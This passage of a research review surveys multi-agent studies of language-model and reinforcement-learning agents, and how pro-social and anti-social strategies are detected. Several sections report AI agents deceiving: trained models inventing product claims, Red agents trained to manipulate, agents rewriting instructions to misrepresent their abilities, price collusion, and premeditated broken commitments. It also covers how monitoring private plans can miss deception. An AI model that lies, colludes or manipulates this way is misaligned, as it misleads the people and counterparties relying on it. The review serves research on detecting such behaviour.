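The false claims were a side effect of the reward. The prompts told the models to stay truthful, and the training did not reward lying itself. But the audience saw the messages without the product descriptions, so it could not penalise an invented detail that made a product sound better. It is less clear that populism was a side effect, because the simulated voters may have liked it. El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones. Training another group on randomly chosen messages would have helped separate the harm caused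 by competition from the harm caused by fine-tuning itself.

El and Zou trained small add-on matrices, called LoRA adapters, without changing the model's original weights. A developer could therefore restore the old model by removing the adapters, but ending the competition alone would not restore it.

### Two groups that train against each other

When two groups train at once, each also has to adapt to changes in the other. In *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026), 150 "Blue" agents travel across a simplified map of New York City and try to avoid billboards, while 100 "Red" agents talk to them and try to steer them past billboards. Agents cannot see which group another agent belongs to. Both groups start from the same small model, Qwen3-4B. After each simulation, the researchers label examples of behaviour as desirable or undesirable, add more examples written by a larger model,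 and update the weights to favour the desirable ones. The goals never change, so this is repeated training under fixed incentives.

| Measure | Before training | Run 8 | Run 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue agents that reached their destination | 46.0% | 44.7% | 57.3% |
| Blue agents that visited a billboard | 76.0% | 70.7% | 76.0% |
| Safe suggestions from Blue agents that other Blue agents followed | 11.8% | 16.9% | 16.5% |
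| Red suggestions to visit a billboard that Blue agents refused | 93.5% | 93.9% | 92.7% |
| Red–Blue encounters involving a Blue agent that visited a billboard at some point | 95.7% | 94.0% | 93.0% |

Trust among Blue agents rose by about five percentage points, but they still ignored more than four fifths of the good advice they received. Exposure to billboards was as high as 82% in run 3, fell in run 8, and was back at its original level by run 10.

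The drop in run 8 is weak evidence of learning. Run 8 had 106 exposed agents instead of 114. Even if the agents were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, as large as the drop. Run 8 was also the best of nine runs. The gain in completed journeys is about twice its standard error, so it is more likely to be real, although run 10 was the best of nine on that measure.

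None of these measures counts false statements. The last row of the table comes closest to measuring successful deception, and it fell only slightly. It also includes agents that would have passed a billboard without any persuasion. Blue agents refused more than 90% of individual suggestions, but 84.6% of the agents that initially refused a suggestion eventually visited a billboard. Sinha and colleagues conclude that repeated persuasion is a greater danger than immediate obedience. Longer journeys may also contribute to this pattern, since an agent that wanders longer meets more Red agents and passes more places.

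The researchers gave the Red agents the job of manipulating others and trained them to get better at it, so deception did not arise by itself in this experiment. Because the Red and Blue agents changed together, the results don't show how much either group improved. Testing each generation of Blue agents against the original Red agents would separate Blue's improvement from changes in Red.

### Selection among agents that never learn

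Selection can change a population's behaviour even if no agent learns. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions placed before each problem. They had no memory, and nobody told them the payment rule or whether their answers were right.

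In the market conditions, each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, correct or not. One market fined agents 500 for each error. Another charged them 1 unit for every token (a short piece of text) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it. Claude wrote the new agent's prompt by revising the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. A neutral condition had no money and replaced two randomly chosen agents each round. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

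| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer | Average income per round | Founding lineages left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | −215 to +70 | 5.1 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | −209 to −60 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | None | 6.7 |

The incomes follow from the payment rules and the average accuracy or token use. In the market with fines, an agent must answer correctly more than 80% of the time to make a profit. In the market with a token charge, it must write fewer than 100 tokens. The average agent in the token-charge market was still losing money in the last round, so there was still pressure to write less.

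Accuracy collapsed because this model calculates more reliably when it writes out its working. Across all agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. Prompts that survived the token charge contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Agents with these prompts wrote less and made more mistakes, but they were not penalized for the mistakes.

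Rewriting can change prompts in a consistent direction even without selection, so the neutral condition serves as a baseline. Accuracy in the neutral runs rose by 29 points, although with ten runs the rise was not statistically significant. Compared with those runs, the token charge lowered final accuracy by 57 points and the fine raised it by 27. The effect of the charge was therefore about twice the 27-point fall from start to finish in its market, while the effect of the fine was about half of the rise from 37% to 94%.

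Low accuracy was a side effect of the market, which charged only for tokens and paid as much for wrong answers as for right ones. The payment rule acted as a reward function for the population, although no individual agent had one. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness.

If the token charge ended, agents would still have prompts instructing them to stay silent. Rewriting the prompts further might slowly restore accuracy, as the trend in the neutral runs suggests, but those runs started from ordinary prompts. In eight of the ten runs with a token charge, every final agent descended from a single founder, so recovery would have to start from very similar instructions.

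### When aggressive strategies compete with cooperative ones

Selection can also act on behaviour that an experimenter requests. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs R = 3, T = 5, S = 0 and P = 1. They turned 25 strategies of each kind into programs. Each player had one of the three attitudes and drew a strategy of that kind for each 1,000-round match.

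Twelve players played a tournament, and then a copy of one player replaced another chosen at random. Players with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied. This repeated until only one attitude remained, and the researchers ran the whole process 100 times for each starting mix of attitudes.

With GPT-4o's basic strategies, two cooperative players averaged 3.00 per round and two aggressive players averaged 1.81. In mixed pairs, the aggressive player averaged 2.09 and the cooperative player 1.55. With these averages as payoffs, greed (the gain from being aggressive rather than cooperative against a cooperative player) is −0.91, and fear (the same gain against an aggressive player) is 0.26. Each round is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the choice between the two attitudes is a Stag Hunt because the cooperative strategies retaliate.

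The outcome therefore depends on the starting population. When the three attitudes were equally common, aggression took over in 14% of runs, compared with the 33% expected by chance. When eight of the twelve players were aggressive, it took over in 66%, close to the 67% expected by chance. With that mix, the payoffs imply that aggressive and cooperative players both average about 1.94 per round, so selection initially favours neither. Claude's aggressive strategies took over less often, in 4% of runs with the equal mix and 36% with the mostly aggressive one.

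Mistakes often helped aggressive strategies spread. When Claude had critiqued and revised its strategies, the aggressive ones took over a balanced population in 16% of runs without mistakes and in 37% when a tenth of moves were flipped at random. Willis and colleagues suggest that accidental defections make deliberate ones harder to recognise.

Here the prompt specified the harmful behaviour, and selection determined only whether it spread. Unlike the arithmetic market, this process produces no new attitudes, so once all the players are aggressive, a later change in payoffs cannot bring the other attitudes back.

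### Copying better-paid peers

Imitation changes agents' strategies without replacing the agents. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues studied it in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) using the Diner's Dilemma, in which a group agrees to split a restaurant bill. An agent that orders the expensive meal gets the full benefit but pays only a share of the extra cost. Eight agents, in two groups, choose between a cheap and an expensive meal and then decide whether to punish others. Punishing reduces the punisher's payoff by k and the punished agent's payoff by p, where p is usually larger.

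Each agent's prompt contains one of four strategies:

- Cooperator-punishers order the cheap meal and punish those who don't.
- Easy-going cooperators order the cheap meal and never punish.
- Reluctant cooperators order the expensive meal until someone punishes them, and cooperate from then on.
- Moralists cooperate, punish defectors, and also punish agents that fail to punish.

After a meal, an agent compares its payoff π_A with the payoff π_B of a randomly chosen peer. It adopts the peer's strategy with probability

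1 / [ 1 + e^(−β(π_B − π_A)) ]

where β sets how strongly the difference in payoffs matters. When the two payoffs are equal, the probability is one half.

Suppose one moralist, one easy-going cooperator and one reluctant cooperator eat together, and the reluctant one orders the expensive meal. The moralist loses 2k by punishing both of the others, and the easy-going cooperator loses p. With k = 1 and p = 3, the moralist ends up 1 ahead of the easy-going cooperator, who copies it with a probability of 73% if β = 1. If p is only 1.5, the moralist is 0.5 behind and the probability falls to 38%. Punished agents must therefore lose enough, relative to the punisher's own loss, or imitation will favour agents that leave the punishing to others.

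Warnakulasuriya and colleagues report that explicit punishment supported cooperation across different mixes of strategies. This shows that the language models could follow the strategies in their prompts, but it is weak evidence that they develop cooperation on their own. None of the four strategies defects forever, and a single punishment makes a reluctant cooperator cooperate permanently. Agents also switch strategies according to the payoff formula, so the models do not have to work out which strategy is better.

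If punishment stopped, the prompts would determine much of the behavior that remained. A reluctant cooperator that had already been punished would keep cooperating, because it is instructed to. But an agent that newly adopted that strategy could defect without being punished, and others might copy its success.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An agent that can rewrite its own instructions can change its strategy without waiting for a more successful peer to appear. Pilgrim and colleagues describe *Evolving Deception* (Ying and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which agents bid for contracts, reflect on the results and rewrite their system instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. Deception was a means of winning contracts, so the market rewarded it whenever a false claim secured one. In the arithmetic market, by contrast,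 wrong answers brought no advantage of their own.

In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* by Tian (2026), which Pilgrim and colleagues also describe, two agents set prices in a market. A separate language model writes strategic guidance for both agents, which they use to coordinate their prices. Because the guidance comes from outside the agents, this is not strictly self-rewriting. Sharing the guidance also makes collusion easier than it would be if each agent revised its own instructions independently. If the model tries to raise both agents' profits, collusion is a direct way to do that.

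In both designs, what the agents learn is stored as text. It would remain after the contracts ended or the market changed, so an agent could carry a habit of exaggeration into its next task. But an operator can recover the original agent at once by deleting the new instructions, while undoing changes to a model's weights requires retraining or a saved copy of the old weights.

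## How are pro-social and anti-social strategies detected as they emerge?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, T = 4, S = 0 and P = 1, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, whatever the partner does. The researcher sees the same move whether an agent cooperates because it values its partner's payoff, because it expects the partner to reciprocate, or because it picked that action at random while exploring. Defection is just as ambiguous, since tit-for-tat defects to retaliate and an exploiter defects to raise its own payoff.

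A pro-social strategy is a rule of play that benefits others but leaves the agent worse off or at risk. An anti-social strategy benefits the agent by harming or exploiting others. Because strategies are rules, a single move can't show which kind an agent is following. Two agents stuck in mutual defection, for example, may each only be protecting themselves.

Researchers look for evidence in the effects of an agent's actions, its responses to others, and its stated intentions. These kinds of evidence can conflict. For example, retaliation in tit-for-tat harms the partner, but it is part of a rule that makes cooperation worthwhile.

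The main experiments below keep their payoff rules fixed within each run, so changes in behaviour come from learning or from a growing history, not from changed incentives.

### Judging acts by their effects

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, classified acts by what they did to the agent and to everyone together. They placed 225 language-model agents in nine city blocks with room for 50 each, and let the agents move between blocks. If ρ is the share of a block that is occupied, each resident's utility is

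2ρ, if ρ is at most 0.5

1.5 − ρ, if ρ is above 0.5

Everyone gets the maximum of 1 when each block has 25 residents. But a slightly overcrowded block is more attractive than a slightly underfilled one. Suppose one block has 20 residents, who get 0.80 each, and another has 30, who get 0.90. An agent that moves from the emptier block to the fuller one gets 0.88, a gain of 0.08, but the total for all agents falls by 1.28. Li and colleagues call this selfish gain. Moving the other way costs the agent 0.06 and raises the total by 1.32, which they call altruistic sacrifice.

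In the next table, altruistic acts raise total utility but not the agent's own, and egoistic acts lower total utility but not the agent's own. In some runs, agents could also post and "like" messages on a shared board.

| Model | Altruistic acts, no board | Altruistic acts, with board | Egoistic acts, no board | Egoistic acts, with board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.3% | 2.7% | 14.5% | 12.7% |
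| o3-mini | 0% | 0% | 54.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 22.7% | 0% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9% | 53.8% | 22.2% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0% | 0% |

Li and colleagues call the first three models "adaptive egoists", which put themselves first but become more altruistic with the board. They call the other three "altruistic optimizers", which serve the group with or without it. The labels fit the models' final outcomes better than their individual acts. All three optimizers reached the best possible distribution in both conditions, and none of the egoists did. But o3-mini never acted altruistically, Qwen committed no egoistic acts until it had the board, and DeepSeek-V3.1 became much less altruistic with it. Some of the percentages may also be based on very few acts. Gemini's are consistent with as few as 13 acts without the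 board and 11 with it.

Even a clear sacrifice can be self-interested. The agent that drops from 0.90 to 0.84 will end up with 1 if the others spread out too, so a selfish agent that plans ahead might make the same move. The prompt also told agents to consider both their own utility and the total, so Gemini may have been following instructions. Li and colleagues looked for motives in the agents' written reasoning, but they used Gemini-2.5-pro as the judge, so Gemini assessed its own explanations.

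### Measuring the whole group

Researchers can also look for signs of pro-social or anti-social behaviour in a group's results. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced four measures for this purpose. Let N be the number of agents, T the number of steps in an episode, and Rᵢ the total reward of agent i.

| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
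|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Σᵢ Rᵢ / T | Who gets the reward |
| Equality | 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ \|Rᵢ − Rⱼ\| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ) | Whether agents are equally rich or equally poor |
| Sustainability | Average time step at which agents collect rewards | How much they collect, and why the resource lasts |
| Peace | Average number of agents not in time-out at each step | Harm by other means, such as overharvesting |

Equality can change without any change in behaviour. If a defector earns 4 and its partner earns 0, equality is 0.5. If the designer adds 5 to every payoff, equality rises to 0.86 for the same play. The formula gives invalid values when total reward is negative. With payoffs of 0 and −3, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma of Altmann and colleagues, equality is 1.5, although it should never exceed 1.

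Perolat and colleagues tracked the four measures in a version of the apple-harvesting game in which agents can fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps. The agents were Q-learners with neural networks. At first they moved at random and apples stayed plentiful. They soon learned to stop using the beam and to harvest faster, so peace rose and sustainability fell. After about 900 episodes they were stripping the field, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random.

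From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered and eventually rose slightly above their original levels, while peace fell steadily. The agents had learned to fire at each other, which kept some of them out of the field and gave the apples time to regrow. In runs without the beam, harvesting was much less sustainable. A researcher who looked only at efficiency and sustainability might have concluded that the agents had learned restraint.

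Sustainable harvesting can depend on excluding others. In a further experiment, Perolat and colleagues let only one of twelve agents use the beam. That agent learned to keep the others out of a small territory, where it harvested sustainably and earned more than they did. The others generally depleted the rest of the map.

The measures can conflict even when every agent cooperates. In *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (2020), cooperating agents that used one communication method, NeurComm, shared rewards less equally than agents using the alternatives, but earned more in total and used the resource more sustainably. Even with all four measures, deciding whether that outcome is better requires a judgement about how much equality matters.

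### Labelling whole policies

Researchers can label each agent's policy to identify which agents are responsible for an outcome, which group measures do not show. Leibo and colleagues did this in Gathering by measuring beam use. They labeled policies below one threshold as cooperative and those above a higher threshold as defecting. They left policies in between unlabeled because cooperativeness is a matter of degree.

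The labels are useful only if the two groups of policies create a social dilemma when they meet. To check this, Leibo and colleagues took cooperative policies from runs with plentiful apples and short time-outs, and defecting policies from runs with scarce apples and long time-outs. They repeatedly drew pairs of policies from these groups and had them play an episode, until the average reward for each pairing settled. Suppose two cooperative policies collect 30 apples each (R), and two defecting policies collect 12 each (P). In a mixed pair, the defecting policy collects 45 (T) and the cooperative one collects 5 (S). Greed (T − R) is then 15 and fear (P − S) is 7, so the choice between the policies is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

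Most of the dilemmas found in Gathering were of this type. Greed came from the chance to remove a rival and take all the apples. Fear arose because two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none.

A low defection score can reflect a lack of skill instead of restraint. In Gathering, agents with larger neural networks defected more. In Wolfpack, a hunting game in which Leibo and colleagues counted captures by a lone wolf as defection, agents with larger networks defected less. The researchers attribute both results to the difficulty of learning to aim a beam at a moving rival and to hunt together. If beam use rises during training, the agents may therefore have become more aggressive or just better at aiming.

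The recovered payoffs also depend on the game's settings. Leibo and colleagues recalculated them for each combination of apple regrowth and time-out length, and some combinations did not produce a dilemma. After an incentive change, a researcher would need to replay the pairings to check whether frequent beam use still counts as defection.

For larger groups, Perolat and colleagues used Schelling diagrams, which plot the average reward for each of two policies against the number of agents that choose one of them. Late in training on the harvesting game, agents that could fire the beam earned more than those that couldn't, however many of each there were. Yet the group's average reward was highest when seven agents did not fire and the rest did, so a group in which some agents fired did better than one in which nobody did. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) still use Schelling diagrams in *SocialJax*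 to verify that their test environments are social dilemmas.

### Why watching is not enough

In a game with only two actions, it can be impossible to identify the rule behind a move, even though the move itself is easy to label. Suppose two agents have cooperated in every round. The agent under study could be following always cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger (which defects permanently once the other agent defects) or win-stay, lose-shift. All four rules prescribe the same moves as long as both agents cooperate, so a longer record of cooperation would not distinguish them.

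If the partner now plays D, C and D, the agent's replies in the three rounds that follow those moves reveal its rule.

| Rule | Reply to D | Reply to C | Reply to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | D | D | C |

The partner's first defection separates always-cooperate from the other rules, and its return to cooperation separates tit-for-tat from grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift differ only in the last reply, when the win-stay, lose-shift agent shifts to cooperation because it has just defected against a defector, which counts as a loss.

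Probing an agent's strategy by defecting can damage the cooperation being measured. In a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, T = 4, S = 0 and P = 1, a partner that plays D, C, D after mutual cooperation earns 11 over those three rounds against always-cooperate, 8 against tit-for-tat, and 5 against grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift. It would have earned 9 by continuing to cooperate. If the partner cooperates from then on, win-stay, lose-shift cooperates at once and tit-for-tat one round later, but grim trigger never cooperates again.

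In a simulation, the researcher can get around this by copying the agent, stopping the copy from learning, and probing it while the original society continues undisturbed. A Q-learner that remembers both players' last moves doesn't need probing, because its preferred action in each of the four states is in its table. The researcher can probe a language-model agent by putting an invented history in a copy's prompt.

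Random mistakes act as unplanned probes, but they can be too rare in a short game. If each agent slips on 5% of its moves, about 36% of ten-round games between two cooperators contain no slips. Mistakes also make individual replies less reliable, since a grim-trigger agent that slips once, on its second reply, looks exactly like tit-for-tat.

### Classifiers trained on familiar strategies

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* used classifiers to infer players' rules from ordinary play, without probing. The researchers generated games by artificial players that followed always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift, with mistakes in either none or 5% of their moves. They then trained several classifiers to identify the rule. An LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time, was the most accurate on games with mistakes, at about 94%.

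They then applied it to ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas between language models, keeping only games in which the classifier labeled both agents with more than 90% confidence. The most common label was win-stay/lose-shift for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%), and always-cooperate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (31.7%). Mistral Large's labels were spread fairly evenly, with 29.9% tit-for-tat, 26.1% always-cooperate, 24.3% win-stay/lose-shift and 19.7% always-defect.

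The 94% accuracy applies to the artificial players. There is no comparable figure for the language models because nobody knows their true rules. Since a short game can fit several rules, the researchers gave it every label that matched the moves. A game of unbroken cooperation therefore counts towards always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift at once. Mistral's nearly even split among those three could come partly from such games, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model switches between strategies.

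Some of the reported findings contradict each other. According to the results section, Llama mostly follows win-stay, lose-shift, but according to the conclusion, it often defects in every round. In the main text, Arabic prompts produce constant defection most often, followed by Vietnamese prompts. In the appendix, English prompts produce it most often, and Vietnamese prompts produce the most unconditional cooperation. The researchers planned an appendix comparison using only the classifier's labels, so the labelling method may have reversed the ranking. The language findings are not safe to use until this contradiction is resolved.

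A more basic problem is that a classifier with four labels can describe a strategy only in terms of those four. Suppose an agent's partner defects in rounds 3 and 6. The agent keeps cooperating through round 9, then deliberately defects in round 10, when the partner can no longer retaliate. Always-cooperate fits this record with one slip, while tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift each need three. If slips occur on 5% of moves and all four rules are equally likely beforehand, an ideal classifier would assign a probability of more than 99% to always-cooperate and treat the deliberate defection as noise.

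The researchers set aside low-confidence games as possible evidence of new behaviour, but a new strategy can also receive a confident label, so a confidence threshold can miss it. One safeguard is checking whether the supposed mistakes are random. If they cluster in the last round or always follow the same event, they are probably part of the strategy.

### Comparing plans, promises and actions

When agents can talk, researchers can also compare what they say with what they do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five language-model agents play six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, and then chose what to do. An agent broke its commitment if it acted differently from its announcement. Shi and colleagues call the break premeditated if the agent followed a private plan that differed from its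 announcement.

How often models broke their commitments varied widely between games. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its commitments in the Diner's Dilemma, where players split a restaurant bill, but only 15.3% in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0% to 61.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 10.2% to 98.6%. Where breaks were most common, more than 90% of them were premeditated.

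A broken commitment is not necessarily anti-social. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents broke 98.4% of their commitments, about as often as GPT-5.2 agents. But Llama agents announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, which earned them 2.99 each per round, while GPT-5.2 agents ordered the expensive meal and earned 2.00. A detector that checked only for broken commitments would have grouped the cooperative Llama agents with the defecting GPT-5.2 agents.

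Honesty can also improve without any improvement in cooperation. In mixed groups of Claude and GPT-5.2, both models ordered the expensive meal in every round. At first they usually announced the cheap one, but by the fourth round they announced their real choice. Their trust in each other, which they rated from 1 to 5, rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, while their payoffs stayed at 2.00.

The models wrote the private plans on request, and these plans may not reflect how the models reached their decisions. The prompt for the final choice also reminded each agent of its plan, which may have encouraged it to follow through. In the games with more than two actions, the published formula for premeditation would also count agents that followed neither their plan nor their announcement, although the written definition excludes them.

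### Detecting a change while it happens

All these methods can describe a finished run. To detect a strategy as it emerges, a researcher must decide after each round whether the evidence justifies an alarm. Statisticians call this a change-point problem, and a simple test for it keeps a running score for each agent. Each defection adds 2 to the score and each cooperation subtracts 1, but the score never falls below 0. The test raises an alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

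Suppose a cooperative agent defects by accident in 5% of rounds, and an agent that turns exploitative defects in half of them. If moves are independent and the score starts at 0, the average waiting times are as follows.

| Threshold | Rounds until a false alarm about a cooperative agent | Rounds until an alarm about an exploitative agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2 |
| 4 | 400 | 6 |
| 6 | 6,800 | 10 |
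| 8 | 109,000 | 14 |

Each increase of 2 in the threshold adds about four rounds of delay and makes false alarms at least 16 times rarer. A researcher watching many agents needs a high threshold. With 100 cooperative agents, a threshold of 4 produces a false alarm somewhere in the group about every four rounds, while a threshold of 8 produces one about every 1,100 rounds.

A test on the group's average cooperation would take much longer to detect a single exploiter. If one agent in 100 turns exploitative, the group's defection rate rises only from 5% to 5.45%. That rise takes about 200 rounds to reach three standard errors, compared with about 14 for the individual score. Even then, the average would not show which agent was responsible.

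A group's average payoff can also hide a victim. Shi and colleagues placed one Llama agent among four Claude agents in the Diner's Dilemma, with Llama announcing first. Llama earned 0.02 per round, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. The group's average was 2.10, slightly more than the 2.00 that each agent would earn if all five defected.

A score based on defection alone also flags agents that retaliate. One exploiter among tit-for-tat players makes its partners defect too, so their scores rise along with its own. The researcher could instead count only defections against partners that cooperated in the previous round, the behaviour that Tennant and colleagues penalised in their moral training. This count measures harm more directly, but it takes longer to detect an exploiter whose partners have already stopped cooperating. After an incentive change, the normal rate of defection may shift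 for the whole group, in which case the test needs a new baseline from matched runs.

DRIVE, the incentive method of Altmann and colleagues, also reacts slowly to new exploitation, because its penalties depend on the victim's average reward. If an agent earns −1 per round for 90 rounds, and its partner then exploits it for ten rounds so that it earns −3 in each, its average falls only to −1.2.

Private plans come before actions, so monitoring them might give warning before any harm occurs. But the share of breaks that were premeditated shows only how many a monitor could have foreseen, not how often a deceptive plan led to a break. Some agents planned to deceive and then kept their word. Monitoring plans would also have missed most of GPT-5.2's breaks in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless someone makes a sacrifice, because only 4.5% of those breaks were premeditated.

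None of these studies tested how early a detector could recognise an emerging strategy. Perolat and colleagues identified their three phases by looking back over complete training curves, without a statistical test. Shi and colleagues reported how often agents broke commitments in each round but did not use those rates to trigger an alarm, and the strategy classifiers labelled whole games. To test early detection, a researcher could switch some agents to a known exploitative rule at a known round, leave matched groups unchanged, and then measure the detection delay in the switched groups and the false-alarm rate in the unchanged ones. Adding exploiters whose rules were absent from the detector's training would show whether it can recognise unfamiliar strategies.

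## How do the two kinds of agent compare, and what do they say about people?

Researchers can compare learning algorithms with language-model agents by giving both the same task. The three comparisons below use algorithms other than tabular Q-learning, partly because Q-learning is slow. A Q-learner that needs about 140 steps to discover a better action would learn little in a game of 15 or 50 rounds, and longer games with language models are expensive.

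### Learning from peers

Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, had ten agents choose among 25 options for 100 rounds. Each option's payoff varied randomly around a fixed average. Before choosing, an agent could look up one peer's choice and payoff from the previous round. No agent's choice changes another's payoff, so this isn't a social dilemma in the usual sense, but if every agent copies, none of them searches for better options.

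The algorithms used the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which adds a bonus to the estimated payoff of each option and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is larger for options the agent has tried less often, so UCB favors exploring those, whereas an ε-greedy learner explores at random. A social version applies the rule twice, once to decide whether to consult a particular peer and once to choose an option.

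The social version earned 25.7 more per agent over the 100 rounds than UCB agents working alone. It kept an advantage when the payoffs changed every 25 rounds, though a weaker one when they changed every 10. The payoffs changed within a run, but both versions reset their estimates at the known times of change. The result therefore shows that peers help algorithms relearn after an announced change, but not whether they help detect an unannounced one.

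Three language models gained no clear benefit from access to peers. With peers, total reward rose 1.5% for Qwen3-14B and 4.0% for Ministral-3-14B, and fell 20.7% for GPT-OSS-20B. None of the differences was statistically significant when the models used the same number of tokens with and without peers. All three models earned 30% to 52% less reward per token with peers, although only GPT-OSS-20B's drop was statistically significant.

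GPT-OSS groups failed because they quickly settled on a few good options and stopped looking for better ones, not because they copied bad ones. In 93% of the cases where Jha and colleagues could make the comparison, the option an agent copied was better than any it had found itself. Some agents also used too many of their 4,096 tokens per round on deliberating, which left too few for acting. Qwen agents with access to peers made a valid choice in only 81% of rounds, compared with 98% for those working alone.

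Jha and colleagues tried to fix both problems. Reserving half the tokens for the final choice raised Qwen's completion rate by about 20 percentage points, and forcing agents to try new options in 15% of rounds made GPT-OSS groups explore more. Neither change gave agents with peers a reliable advantage over agents given the same change but no peers. The models also seem to struggle to weigh what they learn from others against what they could still find themselves.

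The language models also faced changing payoffs, but in a different task with effectively unlimited options. Peers raised GPT-OSS's reward by 0.82 per round when payoffs stayed fixed and by 0.05 when payoffs changed every 25 rounds, but lowered it by 0.03 when payoffs changed every 10. The standard error of the 0.82 figure is 0.47, so even that advantage is uncertain.

### Searching a landscape

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) uses a search game that Mason and Watts designed for groups of people. In each of 15 rounds, 16 agents each pick a cell on a 101 × 101 grid. Payoffs range from 0 to 100 and stay fixed during the game. Each agent sees its own past choices and payoffs and those of three neighbours.

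A Q-table for this game would need 10,201 entries, but a whole group can test at most 240 cells. He and colleagues instead compared the language model gpt-oss-120b with Bayesian learners. The Bayesian learners fit a smooth surface to the payoffs seen so far, so they can estimate the payoff of a cell that nobody has tried. They also estimate how uncertain the surface is at each cell, and choose a cell that combines a high expected payoff with room for improvement.

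| Agents | Average payoff in last round | Games in which the group reached 99 or more | Moves close to a neighbour's previous move | Correlation between copying and payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian learners | 97–100 | 91–99% | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 |
| Language model told to start at random | 93–97 | 62–76% | 86% | 0.42 |
| Language model with the default prompt | 84–91 | 25–54% | 77% | 0.25 |
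| People | Not comparable | Not comparable | 54% | 0.69 |

The ranges for payoffs and games cover three levels of difficulty. People played on different landscapes, so their payoffs can't be compared with the others.

With the default prompt, the language-model agents chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, so nearly every group wasted its first round collecting the same information 16 times. Adding one sentence that told agents to make their first choice at random raised the average payoff over the game by 9.4 points, while the choice of communication network changed it by less than 3 points.

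The Bayesian learners had an advantage because their method suits smooth surfaces, so their lead here may not carry over to other tasks. The copying figures are more informative about the language model. It copied at least as often as the Bayesian learners, but how much an agent copied had little to do with how much it earned. He and colleagues suggest that the model moved towards its neighbours' positions without enough regard for what those positions paid.

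### Sharing a lake

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) simulates agents that fish from a shared lake. An agent's catch is proportional to its effort and to the remaining stock. Each agent must eat a fixed amount every round, so it starves if it catches too little, but the stock collapses if the group catches too much. Agents can also pay to punish others, and they vote on a limit for everyone's catch. The language-model agents received no payoff table and had to infer the consequences of their choices.

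The rule-based agents copied the strategies of peers with higher payoffs, using the same kind of probability formula as in the Diner's Dilemma. Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment at step 15 in some of these runs. Cooperation then collapsed, and the fish ran out faster than in runs where punishment continued. Those runs are a suitable control for the effect of withdrawing an incentive partway through, but Gupta and colleagues tested this only with the rule-based agents.

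The language-model societies were compared across separate runs. When fish regrew slowly, rule-based groups with altruistic starting strategies lasted longest, and larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 followed the same pattern. Smaller models exhausted the lake early whatever their starting attitude. When fish regrew quickly, mixed rule-based groups did best, but the language models showed no such pattern. Some altruistic groups of small models starved because they caught too little. In these fast-regrowth runs, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time and starting attitudes for 2%.

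Gupta and colleagues also tested three language models without voting, without the view of peers' outcomes, and without either. Groups that saw their peers' outcomes but didn't vote lasted 17.6 rounds on average, barely longer than the 16.2 rounds of groups with neither. Groups that voted without seeing those outcomes lasted 27.1 rounds, and groups with both lasted about 23, judging by the reported averages. Seeing peers' outcomes thus added little here too, except for GPT-4o, whose groups lasted only 16.7 rounds with voting alone.

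The rule-based and language-model societies had different rules as well as different kinds of agent. Language-model agents read about their peers' results instead of copying strategies directly, and they decided for themselves whom to punish. Either of these rule differences could explain a difference in survival between the societies.

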